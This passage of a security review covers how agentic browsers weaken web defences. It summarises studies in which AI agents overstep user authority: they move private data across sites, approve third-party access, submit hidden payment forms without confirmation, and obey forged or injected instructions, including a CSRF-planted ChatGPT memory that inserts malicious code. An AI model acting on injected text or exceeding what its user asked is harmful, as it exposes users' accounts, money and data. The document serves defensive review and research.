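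Wang and colleagues tested five detectors that a vendor might use to catch malicious text before the agent acts on it. None had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean pages, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the contaminated pages. Such detectors also can't help when there is no malicious text to find.

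### Leaks without an attacker

SOPBench also includes a test with no attacker. As in the earlier example of the framed bank page, the user asks for a summary of a page that has a source page in a frame. The researchers ran this test only on BrowserOS, with three kinds of source page, three kinds of receiving page and three models.

The agent put data from the frame into the outer page in every run. When the user visited the two pages one after the other, with no malicious text on either, the researchers saw no violations, so the agents in these tests didn't bring up private data from earlier pages unprompted. The accidental violations happened when one page contained another and the user's request covered both.

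The 100% rate is higher than the rates under attack but less surprising, because the user asked for a summary of everything on the page and the agent gave her one. Wang and colleagues count this as a violation because she never asked to move data from one origin to another, and she may not have realised that part of the page came from somewhere else. Some people would say that she authorised the transfer, but Wang and colleagues' reading seems better, since the policy exempts manual copying on the grounds that the user knows what she is moving.

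The result for BrowserOS may not apply to other products. This accident can happen only if the agent reads frames from other origins and a sensitive site allows other sites to frame it. Only some of the agents in the University of Washington tests read such frames. A reviewer can check both conditions using only harmless test pages.

### Separate processes for separate sites

The same-origin policy depends on browser software working correctly, but browsers have bugs. Browsers therefore have a second barrier, called site isolation, for when an attacker exploits a bug.

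A browser consists of several running programs, called processes, whose memory the operating system keeps separate. Renderer processes run the code on web pages and draw the result. A more privileged browser process handles files, the network and the windows on the screen. If the bank's page and an unfamiliar page shared a renderer, an attacker who took control of it through a bug might be able to read both pages, even if the policy forbade it.

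Site isolation gives each site its own renderer. An attacker who controls one site's renderer still can't read another site's memory or get that site's data from the browser process. Lee, Keum and colleagues report in *Site Isolation is Dead* that Chrome adopted this design in 2018. It dealt with 94 reported bugs that could let one site access another's data, and increased memory use by 9% to 13%.

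A site in this sense is broader than an origin. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that two addresses belong to the same site if they share a scheme and a registered domain, such as example.com, even if their subdomains or ports differ. Of the three addresses the browser denied in the earlier example, only the https one belongs to a different site. The other two have different origins but could share a renderer, so the second barrier is coarser than the first.

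Lee and colleagues, a team led from the South Korean university KAIST, studied whether agents preserve this separation and presented their work at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions, the most popular of which had six million users. They left out closed-source browsers such as Comet because their design is much harder to study in detail.

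All nine products had a similar structure. A trusted component took the user's instructions and communicated with the language model. This component got page content from the renderers, which can't be trusted because they handle strangers' pages. The component and the renderers exchanged messages through the browser process.

The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the renderer showing the attacker's own page. This is a demanding assumption, and none of the attacks described earlier in this section requires it. But site isolation is designed for this situation, which does occur. From January 2023 to December 2025, Chrome averaged at least one publicly listed flaw every two months that let an attacker run code in a renderer. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would then need a second flaw to reach other sites, and such flaws are hard to find.

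In the agentic products, the attacker didn't need a second flaw. In eight of the nine, the compromised renderer could send the agent instructions as if the user had typed them. The exception was WebPilot, because it could only read and summarise certain pages. Three of the eight, BrowserOS, Nanobrowser and Eko, would then click, type and open pages on other sites. In all nine products, the renderer could also obtain private data that the agent had stored, such as past conversations, the user's email address, or the key to her account with the model provider. The researchers confirmed the attacks on an older version of Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) that had known flaws.

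Lee and colleagues identify two root causes:

- The trusted component accepted instructions without checking that they came from the user.
- The products let renderers reach stored data without checking which origin was asking.

Neither has much to do with the language model. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would carry out these instructions, because they arrive through the channel reserved for the user. Using that channel also made the attack more powerful than ordinary prompt injection. In the same study, injected text on a web page got BrowserOS to take a single unwanted action 89% of the time, and Nanobrowser 52%, but it failed whenever the task needed several steps. The researchers could complete long tasks with forged user instructions. In one, BrowserOS opened an unpublished paper on a test copy of a conference submission site and sent its abstract to the attacker.

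Ordinary code can fix both causes, though it can't fix prompt injection. The browser process already records where each message really came from, and a compromised renderer can't alter that record, so the trusted component only has to check it. Developers can also move private data into storage that renderers can't reach.

When the paper was published, the researchers were waiting to hear from the other vendors, but BrowserOS had fixed the reported problems. It had also changed its design substantially. A similar attack worked on the new version, and the attacker no longer needed to compromise a renderer first, so a reviewer can't assume that a fix still works after a redesign.

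The paper's title overstates the findings. The operating system kept the processes apart throughout, and site isolation still worked for ordinary pages. The agents provided a way around it because their developers had left out some checks. The results also don't establish whether Gemini in Chrome or Comet has the same weaknesses. A reviewer of those products would have to ask the vendor how the agent verifies that an instruction came from the user, and which of its stored data a renderer can read.

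### Tasks that need data to cross sites

The obvious objection to stricter separation is that many useful tasks require an agent to move data between sites. A user might want it to summarise a news article in an email, or to collect laptop specifications from several shops in a notes app. For *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 56 everyday tasks for a set of mock websites, and 22 of them needed data to cross origins. They included such tasks deliberately, so this isn't an estimate of the share among real requests. The real share is probably not tiny, though, since moving information between websites is one of the chores that people most want to hand over.

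A strict rule would prevent most of this. Trail of Bits has suggested letting an agent that has read from one origin contact only that origin, and an agent that has read from two or more contact none. The reasoning is sound, because nobody can tell which of the pages influenced what the agent does next. But the rule would also stop an agent that had looked up a laptop at one shop from opening another shop to compare the price.

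SOPGuard, the defence proposed alongside SOPBench, takes the gentler approach of asking the user for approval, but this can still be a nuisance. Zverev and colleagues gave it a task that involved checking a discount on a speaker against the usual price on another site. Only the product's name had to pass between the sites, yet SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs.

So the objection is a good argument against banning cross-site transfers, but it doesn't justify how the agents in SOPBench behaved. The same-origin policy has always allowed transfers that the user makes herself or that the site holding the data has arranged. A user who asks her agent to send her order details from a shop to a friend on Discord has chosen the data and where it goes, but she has chosen neither if a stranger's comment causes the same transfer. The browser may receive the same typing command in both cases.

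A reviewer therefore shouldn't mark a product down just because its agent moves data between sites. It matters more whether anything outside the model connects the transfer to a decision by the user. Comparing origins alone can't show this. Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary, partly because an agent can also leak a private email address to a public profile on the same site.

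## Checking defences against forged requests and injected code

The same-origin policy stops an unfamiliar page from reading the user's bank account, but it generally lets that page send requests to the bank. Websites therefore need their own defences against requests that their users never meant to make and against code that strangers inject into their pages. The standard defences against both are old and effective. They still work when an agent is using the browser, but a site can no longer use them to infer what its user wanted.

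### A forged bank transfer

Suppose a bank's website has a form for sending money, with boxes for the recipient's account number and the amount. When the user submits it, her browser sends both values to the bank, along with the cookie that identifies her. The server checks the cookie and moves the money.

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker makes her browser send the same request from another site:

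1. The user signs in to her bank, and her browser stores the cookie.
2. She opens the attacker's page in another tab.
3. That page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank, with the attacker's account number already in it, and a script submits the form.
4. The browser attaches her cookie, because the request is going to the bank.
5. The server sees a valid cookie and an ordinary transfer, and pays the attacker.

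The attacker can't read the bank's reply but doesn't need to. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) calls this attack the web's best-known example of a confused deputy, because the browser adds the user's authority to a request that another site created.

A bank can combine several defences:

- **CSRF token.** The server makes the form's secret value long and random, links it to the user's session, and rejects any submission without it. The attacker's page can't guess the value, and the same-origin policy stops it from reading the bank's form to find out.
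- **SameSite cookies.** The bank can tell browsers not to send its cookie with requests that start on other sites. The "Strict" setting always withholds it. The "Lax" setting makes an exception when the user follows an ordinary link, so that she arrives still signed in. Chrome uses Lax if a site doesn't choose a setting.
- **Origin header.** When a page submits a form, the browser adds a line naming the origin of that page, which the page's scripts can't change. The server can reject a transfer if the line names any origin but its own.

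SameSite compares sites rather than origins, so it doesn't stop a forged request from another subdomain of the same site. This is one reason to use a token as well.

### The same transfer made by an agent

An agent following a stranger's instructions can open the bank's real transfer page, fill in the form and submit it. The bank puts a valid token in the form, as it would for the user, and the agent's submission returns it, so the agent doesn't need to forge anything.

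| What the bank can check | The user sends money | Another site forges the request | A misled agent uses the bank's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Present | Absent if SameSite applies | Present |
| CSRF token | Valid | Missing or wrong | Valid |
| Origin header | The bank | The other site | The bank |
| Did the user want this transfer? | Yes | No | No |

The bank can't check the last row directly. The token shows that a request came from the bank's own form, and the bank infers that the user meant to send it because normally only she can operate that form in her session. With an agent, this inference can fail even though every check passes. Even Strict cookies help little, because the browser may withhold the cookie when the agent first follows a link from another site but sends it once the agent moves to another page within the bank's site.

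The bank still needs its tokens, because without them any page could forge transfers without having to fool an agent.

In June 2026, Hossen tested how readily agents take such actions. The agents used Browser Use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page, and a two-sentence note on the page led the agent to a different origin, where it approved a third-party application's request for access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work, and the page supplied an outside address where a service would then send the account's billing events.

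Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When the page had a harmless note instead of the attack, they didn't attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

Hossen argues that a defence that ties a request to the service's own form, such as a CSRF token, can't distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. The study didn't test this by comparing services with and without tokens, but a token probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent was submitting the real form.

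The result of 73 out of 73 is probably higher than a reviewer should expect elsewhere. The test service had no login step and, unlike some real services, didn't ask for a password again before the approval. Each scenario used one direct, clearly visible note. In a smaller test on different pages, GPT-5.4 approved the request in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 when the note was less direct.

Hossen also tried two defences. The first was an instruction to the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. The second was a check on the server. Before the agent started, the server received a record of exactly what the user's task authorised. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, but the server rejected it every time. It also accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.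 Unlike a CSRF token, which ties a request to a form, this check ties it to the user's task. The test supplied the record directly, but a real service would need a reliable way to receive it.

There is less evidence for commercial products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe forgery through an agent as possible "assuming a working prompt injection", and for four products they showed only that the necessary access existed. Attacks have been completed on real sites, but only in single demonstrations. In Brave's 2025 test, Comet posted a reply on Reddit. In a test by Shapira and colleagues the same year, an extension called Do Browser used a test Twitter account to post a false confession to theft. The sites' ordinary defences didn't prevent either post, but neither case shows how often such an attack would work.

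### A forged request to ChatGPT's memory

The older kind of forgery can also target the service behind the agent. On 27 October 2025, shortly after Atlas came out, the browser security company LayerX reported such a flaw in ChatGPT. A malicious page could make a signed-in user's browser send a forged request that wrote the attacker's instructions into ChatGPT's memory. This step didn't require fooling a model, because the browser attached the user's credentials, as in the bank example.

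ChatGPT could then act on those instructions in later, ordinary conversations. In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked for help with a program, and ChatGPT added code that would fetch and run more code from an outside server. ChatGPT showed a warning, but LayerX thought the user could easily miss it. The flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser, but Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas signed them in to ChatGPT by default. The planted memory also remained active when the user opened the same account on other devices.

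CSRF defences should be able to stop this attack, since the request came from another site's page. LayerX withheld the technical details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't confirm the finding or tell which defence was missing.

OpenAI's response is also unclear. LayerX says it reported the flaw to OpenAI, but neither its report nor The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) includes a reply from the company. Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025) said OpenAI had acknowledged the problem and was reportedly working on patches, but gave no source. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it fixed the flaw.

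Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes a related weakness, in which ChatGPT's web page submitted a prompt contained in a link as soon as the user opened the link. Lax cookies don't prevent this because browsers send them when a user follows an ordinary link, on the assumption that following a link doesn't change anything. That assumption fails when an assistant acts on a prompt in the link.

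A review of an agentic browser should therefore also cover the vendor's own service, including how the vendor protects requests that save a memory, change a setting or start a task.

### Injected code and plain text

A CSRF token is useful only if the attacker can't run code in the bank's own page, where a script could read the token. Getting code into another site's page is called cross-site scripting (XSS). For example, if a customer posts a script as a product review and the shop puts it on its page unchanged, every visitor's browser runs the script as if the shop had written it, with access to the visitor's account there.

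The first defence is sanitising the review. The second is a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that the shop's server sends with the page. It lists the sources scripts may come from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. A strict policy also blocks scripts written directly into the page unless the shop has approved them, so it may stop a script that the sanitiser missed.

Both defences deal only with code, so a plain-text instruction to an agent gets past them. The shop can't delete every instruction, because honest reviews often contain them, such as advice to charge a device before using it.

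Zverev and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe what an attacker can do. They assume the attacker can post a plain-text review on a trusted, properly configured site, but they would regard the ability to post HTML as a flaw in the site. A site can therefore pass a conventional security test and still display text that misleads an agent.

A CSP can also limit where a page's own code sends data, but these limits don't apply when an agent reads the page, opens another site and types what it read into that site.

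### Five browser protections in *Mind the Web*

Shapira and colleagues compared attacks on agents with several browser protections. They built a travel website called City-Explorer, where any visitor could post comments containing text or images. They posted instructions in the comments, then gave agents harmless tasks such as summarising the page.

The researchers tested Do Browser, Browser Use, OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator, and described nine kinds of harm. Do Browser joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on, and revealed an autofilled password. Browser Use sent a local file to the researchers' server. OpenOperator kept reloading a page until it crashed, and Operator summarised information about New York instead of the page the user had asked about.

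Operator was harder to mislead into posting comments because it usually asked the user first. But it posted one without asking after the user said she was going for coffee and told it to handle the task from start to finish.

The researchers also tested Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running each combination of attack and model 20 times, and report success rates of 80% to 100%. They sometimes had to reword an attack slightly for a different model. The rates therefore show what a prepared attacker could do to one framework in 2025, and are weak evidence about newer models or the other three agents.

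In an appendix, Shapira and colleagues explain why five protections didn't stop the attacks:

| Protection | What it normally does | Why a misled agent can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | Stops unauthorised scripts from running | The instructions are plain text, and the agent's own software acts on them |
| XSS filters and sanitisers | Find and remove code in users' posts | Readable sentences contain no suspicious code |
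| Same-origin policy | Stops scripts on one origin from using another origin's data | The agent can move between sites and carry information with it |
| Credential and session management | Keeps sign-in data away from other sites | An extension can act in the user's existing sessions without stealing a password |
| File isolation and system permissions | Let websites use only files that the user selects | Some agents have their own access to the computer's files |

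The table offers an explanation of the results, but the study didn't test it by running the same attacks with each protection switched on and off. The explanation is still convincing for CSP and sanitising, because the attacks contained no script. The study's claim that agents bypass the same-origin policy "entirely" is too strong, since the policy still restricts ordinary scripts. The last two rows depend on the product. A remote agent, for example, can't access the user's local files.

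The table has no row for CSRF tokens. The row on sessions is the most relevant, because an agent acting in the user's session can submit a site's forms with valid tokens.

### How closely these attacks resemble older flaws

Trail of Bits argues that agentic browsers have brought back problems much like XSS and CSRF. Its analysis divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's local state
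- third-party servers, usually including the one that runs the model
- browsing origins, meaning the websites with the user's private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' pages and documents

It then describes four ways in which data can wrongly cross between zones. In "injection", untrusted material enters the chat. In "context in", private data from a website enters the chat. In "reverse context in", something in the chat changes the user's state on a website or in the browser, for example by signing her in. In "context out", information from the chat reaches the outside network.

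Trail of Bits combined these paths in attacks on several products and compared some of them with older flaws:

| What the agent did | Paths used | Older flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated false information from a document | Injection | Reflected XSS, in which a site returns hostile input straight to the user |
| Sent part of the chat to an outsider | Injection, context out | Reflected XSS |
| Read data on a signed-in site and sent it elsewhere | Injection, context in, context out | CSRF |
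| Leaked Instagram contacts or messages after reading a direct message | Injection, context out | Persistent XSS, in which a site stores hostile input and shows it to others |

In another attack, the agent silently signed the user in to an account that the attacker controlled, where she might then enter private information. This attack is similar to login CSRF, which security researchers already knew about.

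Each of an agent's tools may open only one or two of the four paths, so a reviewer can list the paths that each tool opens and then look for dangerous combinations. For example, a tool that fetches web pages without the user's cookies still allows injection, but it can't bring their private account pages into the chat.

The comparison with older flaws is less helpful for deciding how to fix the problem. Trail of Bits calls the third attack in the table "functionally identical" to CSRF, but an attacker who forges an ordinary request can't read the reply, whereas the agent reads the private page and passes on what it finds. A site can stop ordinary CSRF by adding tokens, and XSS by cleaning up what it displays, but neither defence stops an agent from obeying plain text. Zverev and colleagues treat prompt injection as an attack on the agent and assume that the website's older defences work.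 That seems the better way to divide the problem, because the site isn't then blamed for failing to block ordinary text.

Trail of Bits left the products unnamed because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it gave no success rates. Its examples show that the attacks worked on real products, but a reviewer can't tell which ones or whether they have improved. Trail of Bits also warns that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker who misleads the agent might also exploit a known bug in the browser, so a reviewer should compare the product's Chromium version with the current release.

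The older threats also include tricks designed to fool people. Datta, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, argue that earlier research concentrated on prompt injection and overlooked these tricks. They classified 20 attacks, implemented 18, and found that ten existing web threats can return, often stronger, once untrusted content can influence an agent. They tested 14 of the attacks more widely and reproduced them across four major models.

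## Checking defences against disguised clicks

Clickjacking is the best-known trick for making people click a button by mistake. Some defences are rules that the browser enforces, and those work for agents too. Other defences give the user time to notice that something is wrong, which helps only if whoever is clicking is watching the page.

### How clickjacking works

Suppose a page shows the user a button for claiming a prize. The page has also loaded her bank's site in a transparent frame, with the bank's "Confirm" button exactly over the prize button. She sees only the prize button, but the browser delivers her click to the bank's button. The bank then receives a request from its own page with a valid CSRF token, and the same-origin policy does not block it.

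By 2002 people had noticed that a transparent layer could catch a user's clicks, but the industry mostly ignored the problem until 2008. That year security researchers Jeremiah Grossman and Robert Hansen showed that the technique affected Adobe's Flash Player, and named it clickjacking. Attackers soon used it to make people press Facebook's Like button or Twitter's Tweet button without knowing, which spread links to the attackers' sites.

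A disguise can also work without hiding the button. In 2012, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Clickjacking*, tested simulated attacks on 2,064 people recruited online:

- **A false mouse pointer.** The page hid the real pointer and drew another one elsewhere. Of 72 people, 31 (43%) clicked a button that would have turned on their webcam, compared with 4 of 68 when nothing was disguised.
- **A sudden window.** A permission window appeared between the two clicks of a double-click. It caught 43 of 90 people (47%), who would have given away access to their Google data.
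- **A fast clicking game.** A Like button appeared among the targets, and 98% of players clicked it. But 98% also did so when the game used no disguise at all, so this result says more about habit than about clickjacking.

People are therefore a weak baseline. An agent that falls for a good disguise isn't necessarily doing worse than its user would have done.

### Refusing to appear in a frame

Websites first used frame busting as a defence, usually a script that detects when another site has framed the page and breaks out of the frame. *Busting Frame Busting* (Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) studied this defence on the 500 most popular sites and found a way around every version.

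In 2009, Microsoft had introduced a better defence in Internet Explorer 8, an instruction called X-Frame-Options that the server sends with a page. The browser then refuses to show the page in a frame, or allows it only on pages from the same origin. In Dark Reading's *Anti-Clickjacking Defenses 'Busted' In Top Websites*, the frame-busting researchers called this the best long-term solution, although very few of the sites they had studied used it. Two years later, *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) surveyed about two million web pages and found that about 15% of sites had some protection against clickjacking.

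Content Security Policy later gained a rule called frame-ancestors, which lists the origins that may frame a page. It is meant to replace X-Frame-Options, and browsers should follow it instead of the older header when a page sends both.

These rules protect agents as well as people, because the browser applies them when one page tries to load another in a frame, before anyone sees or clicks the result. If the bank's rules forbid framing, the frame stays empty and there is no hidden button to click. This also prevents the accidental leaks from framed pages described earlier. A reviewer can check a site by trying to frame its payment and account pages from a harmless test page.

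But the rules have limits, which also apply to agents. Some pages, such as Facebook's Like button, have to work inside other sites' frames, and Facebook would have to list much of the web as permitted framers. The rules also don't cover disguises that need no frame. In Huang and colleagues' sudden-window attack, the Google page blocked framing, but the attack opened it as a pop-up instead. And the rules don't stop a misled agent from pressing the button on the bank's real page.

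### Delays and warnings made for people

Browsers protect their own permission prompts by disabling the "Allow" button for a moment after the prompt appears, though "Cancel" may work immediately. A participant in a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker explained that this delay "tries to account for reaction time" when a prompt suddenly appears under a click. In 2016, Mozilla treated a missing delay in Firefox as a security flaw because the second click of a double-click could reach a dialog that the user hadn't had time to read.

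The delay works well for people. In Huang and colleagues' double-click test, a quarter-second delay reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 2%, and a half-second delay reduced it to 1%.

But an agent that works from screenshots doesn't watch the screen during the delay. It takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, and clicks when the model responds. Suppose this takes three seconds, and a prompt appears one second after the screenshot. By the time the agent clicks, the prompt has been visible for two seconds, so the browser accepts the click even though the agent has never seen the prompt. Nothing signals the failure, and a longer delay wouldn't reliably prevent it. The agent's software would have to check the screen again just before clicking and cancel if the target had changed.

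Huang and colleagues also tested ways of drawing the user's attention to a sensitive button, such as freezing the screen around it or greying out everything else. There is little reason to expect these to affect an agent in the same way. In another of their proposals, which doesn't depend on attention, the browser compares what is on the screen with how the button looks when drawn by itself, and cancels the click if they differ. Their prototype took at most about 30 milliseconds per click. The comparison should protect an agent that works from screenshots, but it would be less useful for one that chooses buttons from the page's markup, because that agent doesn't rely on the picture the browser checked.

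Such checks don't fully protect even people. *Clickjacking Revisited*, from 2014, describes five attacks that got past a proposed web standard for such checks, with success rates from 20% to 99%. It calls clickjacking fundamentally an attack on human perception, so some of these tricks may fail against agents. For example, the false pointer shouldn't fool an agent that gives the browser exact coordinates, because the agent doesn't watch the pointer to aim.

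### What an agent sees before it clicks

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes agents that receive only a screenshot from those that also receive a labelled list of the page's elements. Both kinds can click something that a person would not.

An agent with access to the page's markup may use elements that a person can't see or reach. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) saw the Browser Use agent open several pop-ups and then press a "donate now" button behind them. The user had only asked for the first sentence of a news article. A person would have had to close the pop-ups first, but the agent was working without screenshots and could press the button while they were open.

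Such an agent also depends on the labels and numbers being correct. In July 2026, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reported that attackers could misdirect clicks by interfering with the identifiers that agents use for page elements. It confirmed the weakness in Claude in Chrome, Nanobrowser and the coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse. People never see these identifiers, so there are no human results for comparison.

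Screenshots avoid that problem but can be out of date. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) examines attacks that change the screen after an agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks. The attacker can already run programs on the user's computer, which a web page's owner normally cannot do. But a page can change its own contents at any time, so the delay between screenshot and click matters on the web too.

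An agent can follow the right plan and still click the wrong element. The defended agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had to deal with cookie notices before they could use a website. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could trick an agent into clicking it and send the agent to an attacker's page. A defence that checks only whether the agent is following its plan would not catch this, because looking for the notice was a legitimate part of the task.

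### A disguised payment button in Operator

A Microsoft team tested clickjacking directly on a commercial agent. Their paper, *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), identifies seven kinds of risk in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Its main example is OpenAI's Operator.

The clickjacking test used an imitation blog with one visible button, labelled for entering the blog. The button was aligned with a hidden form, loaded from another origin, for making a simulated payment. When the user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, Operator pressed the button and submitted the payment form in the user's logged-in session without asking for confirmation. In the site's logs, the click looked like the user's own.

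Jones and colleagues blame the gap between looking and clicking for the attack's success, since Operator planned from a screenshot and didn't check the page again. That gap is real, but their description of the test doesn't say that the page changed in between, so a second screenshot might have shown the same button. The attack seems closer to ordinary clickjacking, and a person would probably have pressed the button too. The researchers didn't test any people, and they gave no success rate for Operator.

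The hidden form also came from another site, so a payment service that refused to appear in frames should have prevented this attack. Operator contributed by not asking the user for confirmation, because it didn't recognise this as a step it should ask about. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that sites ask the user to sign in again before a payment, and that agents check what a button does before pressing it.

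They also found the same kinds of weakness in several internal agents, which they don't describe. OpenAI had introduced mitigations for Operator by the time they published, so the result is evidence of how such agents can fail but a poor guide to OpenAI's current products.

### Pop-ups written for agents

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added malicious pop-ups to two standard sets of computer and web tasks and tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents clicked a pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where one was on the screen. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the pop-ups as advertisements, reduced this rate by at most a quarter.

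The 86% is close to a worst case, because the pop-ups were written for agents and repeated the user's request, which a real advertiser usually wouldn't know. When the researchers had another model guess the request from the screen, the rate fell to 54% for a screenshot agent on computer tasks. For agents that also received labelled elements, it was 34% on computer tasks and 8% on web tasks. Zhang and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that experienced people would recognise and ignore such pop-ups.

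A later study, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), inserted misleading designs into 55 real consumer websites and tested 29 people as well as five agents. The people avoided ordinary pop-up advertisements 86% of the time. Browser Use avoided them 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, while two screenshot-only agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did so 66% of the time. Browser Use also received the page's elements, so it could find a close button that was hard to see.

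The order changed for advertisements disguised as normal buttons. The screenshot-only agents avoided 84% of them, people 60%, and Browser Use between 45% and 69%. In some cases Browser Use had marked the button but omitted the small word "Advertisement" above it. An agent can therefore do better than people on one kind of disguise and worse on another, depending on what its software passes to the model. The samples were small, and no difference between people and any one agent on a particular design was statistically significant.

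These pop-ups were aimed at shoppers, so the better results don't show that the 2024 attack has stopped working. The more recent tests by Wu and colleagues and by Anthropic, described earlier, found lower rates, but not zero for every product. Neither test used the 2024 pop-ups, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from better models.

### Misleading designs on ordinary websites

Many websites mislead visitors without breaking any security rule, using designs known as dark patterns. A shop might automatically add a warranty to the basket, or show a large button for accepting cookies and hide the one for refusing them. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and foreign consumer agencies that found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps examined. An agent will therefore encounter them even when nobody is attacking it.

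For a study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Ersoy and colleagues built four websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) and 14 dark patterns that they could switch on or off. Six agents, all using GPT-4o, attempted 88 combinations of a task and one dark pattern, three times each. On average, the agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time.

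| Agent | Fell for the dark pattern | Avoided it and finished the task | Avoided it but failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Browser Use | 69.3% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| Do Browser | 46.2% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 31.4% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 12.1% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

Agent-E was only slightly more likely than Skyvern to finish a task without being misled, although the first column makes it look about six times safer. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which one of the three weaker agents avoided the dark pattern but failed the task. In most, the agent got stuck or stopped before the pattern could take effect. A low susceptibility rate therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many tasks the agent completed.

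Changing the model didn't solve the problem. On average, three of the agents fell for dark patterns 51% of the time with GPT-4o, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding screenshots made Browser Use and WebArena more susceptible and Do Browser less so. In a small test of warnings, the agents still fell for a dark pattern 43% of the time when given exact instructions for avoiding it.

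Ersoy and colleagues had no human group, so their 41% can't show that agents do worse than people. Guo and colleagues' comparison suggests that, overall, they didn't. The table shows how often each avoided the designs, including three of the hardest:

| Who was clicking | All nine kinds | Options selected in advance | Confusing wording | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67.5% | 44.1% | 46.7% | 17.6% |
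| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 68.3% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 8.6% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 13.3% | 51.2% | 8.3% |
| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0% | 33.3% | 52.3% | 8.6% |
| OpenAI, screenshots only | 63.7% | 24.1% | 44.1% | 14.7% |
| Anthropic, screenshots only | 62.4% | 18.8% | 34.1% | 9.4% |

All five agents had lower scores than people for hidden information and options selected in advance. With about 30 attempts in each cell, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The human participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online. Earlier research found that older and less educated people are easier to mislead, so the agents might have looked better against the general public.

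*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 misleading designs to find out why they fail. People skimmed the page or followed habits from other sites. Agents concentrated on finishing the task, and sometimes noticed a problem without acting on it. Two agents recorded that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, but left it ticked. When a site added an extra item to the basket, 70% of people avoided buying it, but all four agents built on Browser Use bought it. Operator and Anthropic's agent removed the item, and also paused to ask the user about the ticked box.

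The researchers then had people supervise Operator by watching recordings of its work, which they could pause or stop. Supervisors avoided the designs more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 cases, and less often in 2. But they noticed fewer of the designs, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had chosen. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided tricks they hadn't noticed, a protection users lose when they leave the agent to work alone.

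## Checking defences against fake websites

In phishing, a fake website imitates a real one to collect passwords, card numbers or other private information. Suppose a user receives an email saying that her bank has frozen her account. She follows the link to a copy of the bank's sign-in page and types her password, which goes to whoever built the copy. The same-origin policy doesn't help, because the copy reads only what she types into it. The bank's CSRF tokens and rules about frames don't help either. Her password is safe only if she notices that the site is fake or some software keeps the password from reaching it.

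### Signs for people and checks by software

Users can check a site's domain name in the browser's address bar. Browsers have also long shown a lock icon, or the letters "https", when the connection is encrypted and the site has a valid certificate. A certificate is a file in which a recognised authority confirms that the site controls its domain name. The lock is weak evidence of honesty because a fraudster can get a certificate for a domain they own. Bad spelling or an odd logo may also reveal a fake.

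Other protections use software to compare addresses. A blocklist is a list of known fake sites, and the browser shows a full-page warning when the user tries to open one. A password manager saves each password with the site's domain and offers to fill it in only there. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that works only for the site where the user created it.

| Protection | Who or what decides | What can change when an agent browses |
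|---|---|---|
| Address bar | The person | The agent may not receive the address |
| Lock icon and certificate details | The person | They lie outside the page that the agent reads |
| Spelling and look | The person | An agent that works from text can't see a wrong logo |
| Full-page warning | Code stops the page, then the person decides whether to continue | The agent may make that decision |
| Blocklist | Code | Nothing, if the agent's browser uses one |
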